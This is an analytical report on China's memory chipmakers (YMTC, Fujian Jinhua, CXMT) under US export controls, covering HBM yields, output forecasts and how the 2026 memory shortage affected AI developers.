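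Future generations of HBM will probably need hybrid bonding, so YMTC's experience with it would be useful. But joining two wafers is easier than making a tall stack. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, bonding two whole wafers produces pairs that are 81% fault-free, while bonding eight produces stacks that are only 43% fault-free. HBM makers avoid this problem by testing the dies and stacking only good ones, so YMTC would have to learn to place and bond individual dies very precisely.

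YMTC's engineers have also proposed high-bandwidth flash, which would put stacks of flash memory close to an AI processor. It could hold far more data than HBM. But flash is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's parameters, which don't change while the model runs, better than the constantly changing key-value cache.

### Why Jinhua stopped and YMTC continued

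| | Fujian Jinhua in October 2018 | YMTC in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Not yet in volume | In volume since 2019 |
| Source of the technology | UMC | Mainly its own engineers |
| Equipment | Installation unfinished, some orders not delivered | Complete production lines |
| Chinese toolmakers | Weak | Able to supply some of the tools |

Both companies had large amounts of state funding, so money does not explain the difference. YMTC's owners could absorb a loss of 19 billion yuan in one year, and Jinhua survived for years with its project stalled. But after UMC and the toolmakers left, Jinhua had no way to turn money into memory, because it had no finished process of its own and its staff had little chance to learn by running a factory.

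By contrast, YMTC's staff had three years of mass-production experience when the Americans left. At the end of 2025 the company had 4,704 people in research and development, almost a third of its workforce. It could keep selling its existing chips while it tested replacement tools one at a time. A factory still waiting for several essential machines has nothing to sell until all of them work.

Jinhua also depended on UMC, a partner vulnerable to American pressure because it faced criminal charges in the United States and had its own business to protect. The lawsuits might have delayed Jinhua even without the Entity List, so the listing alone could probably do less than Jinhua's long stoppage suggests.

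Jinhua stopped because it lost its partner, its suppliers and their engineers all at once. Lithography does not explain why its outcome differed from YMTC's, since Jinhua's planned 32-nanometre process did not need EUV machines and ASML was still working in its factory until the listing.

CXMT's position is closer to YMTC's than to Jinhua's, because it already makes DRAM in volume with its own staff. Jinhua's listing halted its production for years. CXMT is not on the Entity List, and adding it now would be unlikely to have the same effect on its ordinary DRAM production. Its HBM work is at an earlier stage, so losing a few specialised tools could do more harm there.

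### How far flash memory can stand for DRAM

YMTC's recovery is weaker evidence about DRAM than about flash. A flash maker can fit more storage on a chip by adding layers, which depends mainly on deposition and etching. A DRAM maker mostly has to shrink its memory cells, which requires finer lithography. The leading companies now use EUV for their newest DRAM, and China cannot buy EUV machines. Stockpiled DUV machines can print finer circuits through repeated exposures, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

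DRAM also tolerates fewer faults than flash. A flash drive can correct many errors and stop using damaged areas. DRAM makers can replace some faulty cells with spares, but the rest of the chip has to work quickly and reliably. In HBM, one bad die can ruin the whole stack. A yield high enough to sell flash at a profit may therefore be too low for HBM.

The comparison works better for the steps that turn DRAM into HBM, such as etching deep holes, thinning wafers and bonding, which are closer to what YMTC does well. Older HBM also needs less advanced DRAM. HBM2E came out in 2019, before any company used EUV to make DRAM in volume, so Chinese makers could potentially produce a version without it. The lack of EUV becomes a greater handicap with each generation, because Chinese makers have to match denser and more power-efficient DRAM dies.

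## CXMT: how fast China's largest DRAM maker is closing the gap

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM and the Chinese company closest to producing HBM in volume. By December 2026 it had begun to produce HBM3E, which the leading makers have sold since 2024. But most of its stacks failed, and those that worked performed more like HBM3. China's HBM output in 2026 was probably about 1% of the world's.

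### State money, Qimonda's designs and hired engineers

In 2015 China tried to acquire Micron and failed. According to Tech Buzz China Insider, a newsletter on Chinese technology companies, the failure showed how much China depended on foreign DRAM. Hefei's city government then worked with the chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming to build a Chinese producer. Private investors held back, so city-owned funds reportedly took 80% of the first project, a factory planned to cost 150 billion yuan. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists Anhui province and China's national chip fund among the other main backers.

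CXMT obtained technical files from Qimonda, the bankrupt German DRAM maker, licensed its patents, and hired experienced engineers from abroad, whereas Fujian Jinhua had depended on a partner. Some of this hiring led to criminal cases in South Korea, where prosecutors charged several former Samsung employees with passing DRAM manufacturing secrets to CXMT. In 2025 a Seoul court sent a former manager to prison. Samsung had also learned from engineers who changed employers, and controls on chips or machines do little to stop engineers from taking their knowledge with them.

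By 2019 CXMT could process 20,000 wafers a month, making DDR4 and its low-power equivalent for phones on a 19-nanometre process. It then moved on to DDR5, and in January 2025 the consultancy TechInsights confirmed that CXMT could make it on a process of about 16 nanometres (Wang, *Mapping China's HBM Advances*). These chips were about as dense as those the leading manufacturers made in 2021, which suggests that CXMT was roughly four years behind in ordinary DRAM.

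CXMT's sales have since grown quickly. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) puts the company's share of the world DRAM market at 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% in the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 10% a quarter later. CXMT grew partly because foreign companies moved factories and research to HBM and server memory, which left it more of the phone and computer market.

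CXMT's factories are growing even faster than its sales. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will add 85,000 wafer starts a month in 2026, compared with 60,000 at SK Hynix, 30,000 at Micron and 15,000 at Samsung. That would bring CXMT to about 350,000 wafer starts a month, close to Micron's total. The investment research firm Morningstar expects 325,000, about a sixth of the three leaders' combined capacity. Counterpoint Research expects 420,000 in 2027 and reports that CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030.

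These wafer counts overstate CXMT's strength. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT spends over 30% more than its rivals to make each bit of DDR5. This is within the 15% to 40% cost gap that the learning curve predicted for a newcomer that also learns from other companies. The higher cost matters little while memory prices are high, but it could cause large losses in a slump.

### Finer DRAM without EUV

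Better DRAM dies let an HBM maker build stacks that hold more memory and use less power. The industry calls its recent DRAM process generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from oldest to newest. In late 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) placed CXMT at 1z, three generations behind the 1γ memory that the leaders were shipping. A 1z process is good enough for HBM3, but Wang considers 1α or 1β essential for HBM3E.

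The hardest features to print include the tiny contacts that connect each memory cell to its capacitor and to the wire that reads it. A contact that lands slightly off target can touch the wrong part of the cell. EUV machines print such fine patterns more directly. A factory with DUV machines can use self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which it prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each. Repeating the process on the walls gives four lines for each one printed.

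Zakaria cites estimates that EUV cuts process steps for advanced DRAM by 20% to 30% and improves yield by 3% to 5%. DUV is thus more expensive to use, but still workable. Micron relied on DUV through 1β and used EUV for only one layer at 1γ. Zakaria therefore expected that CXMT could reach 1β but would stall at 1γ.

On 20 September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation process, G5. Zhang and Tao (2026) report the company's figures in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*. G5 uses quadruple patterning, has a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres in the active areas of its memory array, and yields at least 50% more dies per wafer than the fourth generation. Evertiq's *China’s CXMT says 5th-gen DRAM platform enters mass production* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that CXMT designed the process to lower costs and power use.

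G5 also uses high-k metal gates, which replace the usual materials in the transistors around the memory array to make them faster and reduce leakage. Zakaria had reported that CXMT was struggling with these gates, which was lowering yields. The obstacle was CXMT's lack of experience, not export controls, and the company seems to have solved the problem well enough for mass production within a year.

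CXMT claims that its G5 process is comparable with the most advanced processes in mass production (Li, 2026, *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough*). But CXMT says G5's capacitors are 45 times as deep as they are wide, while Zakaria cites estimates closer to 60 for advanced DRAM, which casts some doubt on the claim. CXMT also did not give a yield.

The first G5 products are phone memory, a market where CXMT is already near the front. *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes a flagship phone with CXMT's LPDDR6 chips, one of the earliest uses of the newest phone memory standard. HBM needs a separate die design, and success with phone memory does not show that CXMT can stack dies reliably.

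### From single dies to finished stacks

CXMT began mass-producing HBM2 in the second half of 2024, according to reports cited by Wang. It then skipped HBM2E, probably because Chinese AI chips already used foreign HBM2E and would have moved to newer memory by the time CXMT's version was ready. After HBM3, it started trial production of HBM3E in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* lists Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, among the companies testing it.

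The TSVs that connect the layers probably don't limit CXMT. The holes are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can make holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred deep. The machine may perform worse or run slower than advertised, but Zakaria notes that CXMT's via-making capacity already rivals that of other memory makers. Some foreign suppliers can also still help. Epoch AI lists Tokyo Electron's via-etching machines as uncontrolled, although the tools that fill the holes with metal are controlled.

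Few export restrictions apply to wafer thinning, and almost none apply to dicing and bonding. The difficulty is handling the dies, which bend easily once they are only a few tens of micrometres thick. A bent die may not connect properly to the one below.

CXMT has reportedly chosen SK Hynix's bonding method, which joins all the layers in one pass, for HBM3 and later generations. The method is faster than pressing each layer into place, and the finished stack carries heat away better, but thin dies are more likely to warp. SK Hynix solved that problem by adding a temporary bonding step, which CXMT may copy.

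The liquid compound that fills the gaps between the dies may be harder to copy. SK Hynix developed it over several years with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT may be buying its compound from the Chinese company Huahai Chengke, though this is unconfirmed. Each compound has to suit the factory's process, so Zakaria expects CXMT and its supplier to need years to reach a high yield.

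Heat makes these faults more serious. The stack sits next to a hot processor, and the dies in the middle have no direct way to cool. Zakaria calls HBM failures the leading cause of AI chip failures. A stack that passes its factory tests may therefore still fail in a data centre, and the expensive processor beside it would be lost too.

The base die will become a larger problem with HBM4. It limits the speed of even the best DRAM, and a memory maker's own DRAM process is no longer well suited to making it. Micron still used its DRAM process for the HBM4 base die and reached about 9 gigabits a second per connection, while Samsung and SK Hynix used logic processes and reached 10 or more. Zakaria estimates that CXMT could follow Micron's approach with about 10% less bandwidth.

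Even Micron is turning to TSMC for its HBM4E base dies. CXMT could use a 12-nanometre base die, which the leading makers also offer as a cheaper option, but its memory would be slower and use more power. TSMC could probably make better base dies for CXMT without breaking the export rules, but might refuse for political reasons. CXMT would also struggle to make the finer DRAM for HBM4E without EUV machines. CXMT can overcome most of the obstacles up to HBM4 with practice, but HBM4E requires machines or suppliers it may not be able to get.

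### Low yields and taller stacks

Reuters reported in October 2026 that about 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of its two sources said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to improve the yield. It planned limited production within two months because Chinese chip designers could not get enough HBM elsewhere.

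Later estimates disagree about how much the yield has improved. According to 장 (2026), in *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had estimated about 25% after final testing. The two estimates may be for different stages of production, since a stack can pass earlier tests and fail the final one.

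Because faults compound from layer to layer, a success rate of 90% per layer leaves only 43% of 8-layer stacks and 28% of 12-layer stacks working, compared with 92% and 89% at a rate of 99%. Working backwards from the yield *Y* of a stack with *n* layers, the success rate per layer is

*p* = *Y*^(1/*n*)

The table applies this to the yields reported for CXMT and SK Hynix, assuming that every stack has eight layers and that all losses come from independent faults in those layers.

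| Yield of 8-layer stacks | Success rate per layer | Yield of 12-layer stacks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 13% |
| 40% | 89% | 25% |
| 70% | 96% | 59% |

To get from 25% to 70%, CXMT would have to cut failures per layer from 16% to about 4%. Starting with eight layers makes sense because, at CXMT's current failure rate, a 12-layer stack would use 50% more dies and work only about half as often, as the last column shows.

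The losses may come mainly from making the dies rather than stacking them. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) seems to give a yield of 30% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them, for a combined yield of 21%. If this is right, CXMT stacks dies fairly well but needs to improve how it makes them. However, the wording is unclear and the site is small, so the split needs better evidence.

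Low yields are normal at the start of production. 장 cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had HBM3E yields of 10% to 20% when they began in 2024, though neither company publishes its yields. Observers in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027. The Korean companies apparently took up to two years to reach about 70%, so CXMT would have to raise its yields much faster than they did to meet that forecast.

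### How much HBM China can make

Forecasts of Chinese output in 2026 use different units. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks. AI Frontiers expected Chinese companies to make 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the chips work. Its arithmetic only works if "dies" means stacks:

7,000,000 / 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

Seven million single dies would make just 875,000 eight-layer stacks, or about 77,000 working chips.

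Epoch AI expresses its estimate as 240,000 finished Huawei 950DT chips, each with four 24 GB HBM stacks. If 80% of packaged chips work, Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks to make them. Epoch AI expects other Chinese designers to take a share of CXMT's HBM too, which would bring total Chinese output to about 1.6 million stacks.

| Forecast for 2026 | Stacks (millions) | GB per stack | Total (millions of GB) |
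|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026, counted as stacks | 7 | 16 | 112 |
| AI Frontiers, counted as single dies | 0.9 | 16 | 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.6 | 24 | 37 |

The first three rows assume 16 GB per stack, as in Huawei's 910C. In gigabytes, the estimates from Patel and colleagues and from Epoch AI are similar, and each is around 1% of the world's HBM supply.

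The AI Frontiers figure is about three times as high as Epoch AI's, perhaps because of timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. A standard wafer holds about 580 dies of 110 square millimetres, roughly the area of an HBM2E stack. Those dies would make 72 stacks of eight if nothing failed, or 18 at a yield of 25%. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would therefore produce about 6.5 million stacks, close to AI Frontiers' figure. Epoch AI's figure is about a quarter of that because Epoch assumes the expansion comes late and allows for the time it takes to turn wafers into finished chips.

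Events in 2026 support the lower figures. CXMT was still making HBM3E on a trial basis in October, and the opening of its 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai slipped from the middle of the year to the end. Even the estimate of 1.6 million stacks could be too high.

Output could still grow very quickly. The next table shows how many stacks CXMT could make a year at each wafer rate SemiAnalysis forecasts, using the same 72 stacks per wafer before losses.

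| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Millions of stacks a year at 25% yield | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 6.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 22 | 35 | 61 |

Raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple output from the same number of wafers. This improvement matters almost as much as the planned growth from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, and the controls on new machines do less to prevent it.

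CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly. An ordinary DRAM wafer yields more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, so CXMT gives up a lot of ordinary memory, at a time of high prices, for every wafer it switches to HBM. HBM accounts for only 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026 and 20% in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis' figures. The prospectus for CXMT's public share sale in July 2026 did not include a dedicated HBM project. CXMT may still pay for one from its general funds, and political pressure to supply Huawei could outweigh the lost profit.

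### Measuring the lag

CXMT's distance from the leaders depends on which stage of production one compares.

| Stage | Leading makers | CXMT | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 in volume | 2016 | Second half of 2024 | About 8 years |
| HBM3 samples | 2022 or earlier | October 2025 | 3 years or more |
| HBM3E samples | 2023 | August 2026 | About 3 years |
| First commercial HBM3E production | 2024 | November 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
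| HBM3E yield of about 70% | By 2026 | Mid-2027 at the earliest | Not yet known |

CXMT is about four years behind the leaders in HBM performance. Its HBM3E performs more like HBM3, which the leaders introduced in 2022, so its lag in HBM3E is longer than it looks. CXMT also trails by at least one full generation, since the leaders now sell HBM4 and Samsung had sent customers samples of HBM4E by July 2026.

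Forecasts of CXMT's progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In January 2024 SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT could ship HBM3E by the middle of 2025, which was more than a year too early. In December 2024 Wang put CXMT six to eight years behind, then cut the estimate to three or four years in spring 2025. The estimates differ because the first was based on the product CXMT was selling, HBM2, and the second on its plans to make HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027.

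The second estimate was closer, though slightly too cautious. Wang thought it unlikely that CXMT would bring HBM3E to market in 2026, and as late as September Tom's Hardware expected mass production in 2027. If Morgan Stanley is right, mass production began in November. Zakaria was close on yields, reporting expert forecasts that CXMT's HBM3 yields would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026.

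Since 2025, CXMT has tended to reach its next product sooner than forecast, but its output has been far below the highest forecast. Output matters more for AI development, because a few thousand HBM3E stacks are enough for samples but not for a data centre.

The lag may not keep shrinking. Huawei plans to raise memory bandwidth from 4 TB a second on the 950DT to 14.4 TB a second on the Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to offer memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. The leaders introduced those generations in 2023 and 2026, so CXMT would still be about two to five years behind.

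### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

CXMT's history gives only limited support to critics' argument that export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers sooner, because most of the effort began before the HBM control. Hefei had backed the company since 2016, and CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2 in 2024 and began developing HBM3E as early as that year. Plans for the Shanghai packaging plant may also predate the control, since the plant was originally due to open in mid-2026 and a factory of that size usually takes years to plan and build.

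The dates do not show whether the HBM control prompted the work, because Chinese companies had known since about March 2024 that such a control was likely. Some of the work that year may have been a response to the threat. Earlier American controls on chips and chipmaking machines had also given China reasons to want its own memory.

China evidently wants its own memory industry even where it can import freely. The United States has not banned the sale of ordinary DRAM to China, yet local governments and the national chip fund paid for CXMT's factories, and CXMT's share of the world market doubled in a year. Morningstar expects Beijing to require Chinese internet companies to buy some of their DRAM from CXMT while still letting them buy foreign memory.

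The control gave CXMT customers for its HBM3E, which Reuters' sources expect to cost more than comparable foreign memory even though it performs worse. If T-Head and Cambricon could buy from Samsung, they would have little reason to test CXMT's version. Now they may buy whatever works, and each batch gives CXMT experience and money to improve the next one. CXMT's decision to start production at a yield of 20% to 30% is the clearest sign that the shortage has sped up its work.

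The benefit to China has been small so far. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million foreign stacks, which held about 208 million GB. CXMT and XMC will replace less than a fifth of that capacity in 2026, even if the control is responsible for all their output.

The effect could be larger later. If the control brought CXMT's expansion forward by one year, without it CXMT would devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2028 instead of 100,000. But without the control, Chinese companies could also buy HBM from Samsung, so they would not necessarily have less memory. CXMT's faster expansion mainly shortens the period in which the United States can cause a shortage by withholding HBM.

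The December 2024 package also restricted the tools for making HBM, and Wang reports that American toolmakers told their maintenance staff at CXMT to leave. These measures make it harder for CXMT to raise output, even with guaranteed customers, so the net effect could be to delay its progress.

CXMT also still relies heavily on foreign equipment and materials. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* notes that CXMT and SMIC have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools and still import large amounts of chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes. By Zakaria's figures, China makes about 15% of the advanced etching machines it needs and 5% to 10% of the deposition machines. In spring 2025, Wang estimated that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. SemiAnalysis expects most of the growth in CXMT's HBM capacity to come after that, when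 the company will depend on the machines that Chinese toolmakers can build and those that Japanese and Dutch companies may still sell.

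## The 2026 memory shortage and the leading AI developers

American AI developers can legally buy any memory they like, but in 2026 there was not enough of it. Their experience is a useful comparison with China's because it shows how rich companies cope with scarce memory when no government restricts them. They paid far more for memory, planned chips with less of it, and took supply away from phones and PCs. So far, the world's AI computing power has kept growing at about its earlier rate.

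### Why memory ran short

World DRAM revenue reached about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Manufacturers shipped about 4% more bits, so each bit cost roughly 4.5 times as much. The average price was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per GB.

HBM is part of the cause, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. At the third-quarter rate, the industry ships about 53 billion GB of DRAM a year. Epoch AI's figures imply an HBM supply of roughly 3.2 billion GB in 2026, which is 6% of that total but takes up about 16% of the wafers. If manufacturers had used those wafers for ordinary memory, they would have made about 12% more memory overall. That loss is serious when buyers cannot easily use less, but it probably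 does not explain the whole price increase.

AI companies also need more ordinary memory. TrendForce found that cloud companies were ordering more memory for general-purpose servers to support AI agents (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). Memory makers have moved capacity from phones to servers, where profits are higher, and PCs may get less in 2027.

New factories take years to build. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over the next five years. That is about 15% growth a year, but HBM output can grow faster if makers convert existing DRAM lines. TrendForce expects HBM output to rise by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand, according to *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (财联社, 2026).

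The podcast SuperDataScience reported that all three HBM makers had sold most of their supply well into 2026. Han expects long-term contracts to worsen the imbalance in 2027 (*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, 2026). In a later article, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), Han cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since it can hardly mean total output.

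Memory prices should rise more slowly from now on. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts of quarterly price increases, which shrink from 10–15% at the end of 2026 to 0–5% in the second half of 2027. Together, these increases would make ordinary DRAM 19% to 51% more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

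TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects their total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. On these figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. That seems extreme for companies that are still building data centres, so the 68% may be too high.

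### How buyers adapted

Large buyers signed long-term contracts, some of which keep the price within an agreed range. 蘇 reports that some sellers' server memory prices were rising more slowly than the market average in late 2026 because of these limits. Nvidia also formed a $500 billion partnership with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, which includes joint development of HBM4 and HBM4E.

Nvidia is also considering less memory for the Rubin Ultra, the AI chip it plans to release in the second half of 2027. It originally announced 1 TB of HBM4E per chip. By August 2026 it had tested at least three versions with less, including samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, both below the current Rubin's 288 GB. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving from 12-die to 8-die stacks. Nvidia has not announced a final design.

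A shorter stack holds less data but can keep the same bandwidth, because it has the same number of connections to the processor. Nvidia can therefore use a third fewer DRAM dies in each stack without slowing decode for a model that still fits in memory. Shorter stacks are also easier to make.

The table shows what Nvidia and its customers would gain and lose, assuming every version has the processor Epoch AI expects, with 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The last column is calculated for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and leaves out the space needed for users' caches.

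| Memory per Rubin Ultra | Trillions of operations per second for each GB | Chips from a million GB of HBM | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 38 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 256 GB | 148 | 3,900 | 4 |
| 192 GB | 198 | 5,200 | 5 |

With 256 GB per chip, Nvidia could make almost four times as many chips from the same memory, but customers would have to connect more of them to run a large model. According to 财联社, SemiAnalysis expects the money saved on HBM to go into switches and optical links between chips. Several cloud companies are also considering putting less HBM in the AI chips they design.

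Slower memory offers only limited relief because it is also scarce. Nvidia has halved the capacity of the LPDDR modules that accompany its Rubin chips because of a shortage that TrendForce expects to last into 2027. GDDR7, the graphics memory that suits prefill chips, is also in short supply because makers prefer to use their advanced production lines for server memory.

Some companies are turning to chips that rely on SRAM inside the processor. *Inference Inflection*, a short summary of industry trends, lists partnerships between Nvidia and Groq and between Amazon and Cerebras that split prefill from decode. Presumably the SRAM chips handle decode. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that using it in place of HBM increases demand for logic wafers, which were also scarce in March 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

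### Whether the shortage has slowed AI computing power

Epoch AI's data show no clear slowdown from the shortage. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, but that surge followed the release of ChatGPT and ended well before 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July.

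Other measures have grown faster:

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power | 3.3 times | Average since 2022 |
| Total computing power | 2.6 times | Latest year measured |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1 times | Trend reported in May 2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | Latest year measured |
| Text processed by AI models | About 10 times | Latest year measured |

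The 3.3-fold average comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the 2023 surge, so the lower figure for the latest year does not by itself point to a memory problem. The latest year's figures come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which uses an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. The capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as raw computing power, but it should have grown more slowly if scarce memory had already held back the chips on sale.

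Individual suppliers also expanded quickly during the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the computing power Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026.

These figures cannot show how fast computing power would have grown with plentiful memory. Growth might have been faster, though shortages of logic wafers and data centres would have limited the gain. Memory makers also protected AI customers by supplying less to other buyers. Phone production is shrinking, and SuperDataScience reported that Nvidia cut production of its consumer graphics cards by 30% to 40% in the first half of 2026.

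A slowdown could still come in 2027. If HBM output grows by 55%, computing power can grow 2.5-fold only if each GB of HBM supports about 60% more of it. Nvidia's newer chips make that possible. The B300 does about 47 trillion 4-bit operations per second per GB, and a 256 GB Rubin Ultra does more than three times as many. Nominal computing power might therefore keep growing while each processor has less memory, which would hurt long conversations and large models most.

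#### Demand is growing faster than supply

The shortage exists even though supply is growing because demand is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate at the end of 2025, using an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, and checked the model against real test runs. It put world demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand overtakes capacity after

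*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(10/3.4)

years, where *S* is capacity and *D* is demand.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Capacity (tokens per second) | Time until demand overtakes it, low estimate of demand | High estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already overtaken |

Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so the real dates would be somewhat later. Many requests also go to smaller models. But the table shows why agents, which use very long prompts, run short of capacity first.

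AI companies have already had to ration their services. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant surged. These decisions reflect a general shortage of computing power, of which memory is only one part.

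Anthropic and OpenAI can still get a larger share of the supply by spending more. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing power. Export controls prevent a Chinese developer with the same budget from legally buying the same chips, and it could not easily get around that limit by spending more.

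### How the shortage affects export controls

The shortage makes smuggling more expensive because it raises the world price, and Chinese buyers have to pay a premium on top of that. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $24 to $44 per GB in 2027 ($3 to $5.50 per gigabit). The Shenzhen broker's price for HBM3E, $111 to $167 per GB, was at least two and a half times the top of that range.

Higher prices also mean less memory may be reaching China than analysts thought. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM by dividing the distributors' unexplained revenue by $15 per GB, which is now the average price of ordinary DRAM. If the true price was $30, the same revenue would account for half as much HBM, enough for 40,000 Huawei 950DTs instead of Epoch AI's 80,000.

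The Korean makers now lose little by obeying the control. Samsung earned a fifth of its HBM revenue in China in 2024, but it now has strong demand for its HBM4 elsewhere. This may change if demand falls, because a maker with unsold stacks would again have a reason to sell to China.

#### CXMT's profits

The same high prices have made CXMT highly profitable. It earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* that the company expected a profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, for the first nine months. It had made a loss in the same period of 2025.

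That profit is more than seven times the cost of CXMT's planned HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, and close to the planned cost of its whole first factory project in Hefei. CXMT can now cover years of losses from low HBM yields without new state money. It can also order more from Chinese toolmakers, which helps them improve. But it cannot buy the machines that the United States and its allies refuse to sell, so the money speeds up its HBM work less than it would if CXMT had free access to equipment.

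Foreign PC and phone makers have more reason to buy from CXMT as the three leading memory makers move capacity to servers. The HBM control does not stop them, because it restricts selling memory to China, not buying it from China. Such orders would bring CXMT more income and experience, but they would also use wafers that could have gone to HBM. They have not yet visibly raised CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue, which 박 reports slipped from 10% to 9% in the third quarter.

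#### Ordinary DRAM or HBM

High DRAM prices give every memory maker a reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM needs three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer. At the third-quarter DRAM price, that would be about $46 per GB, slightly above the top of TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027. The leading makers still have reasons to produce HBM, including long-term contracts and the risk that DRAM prices will fall.

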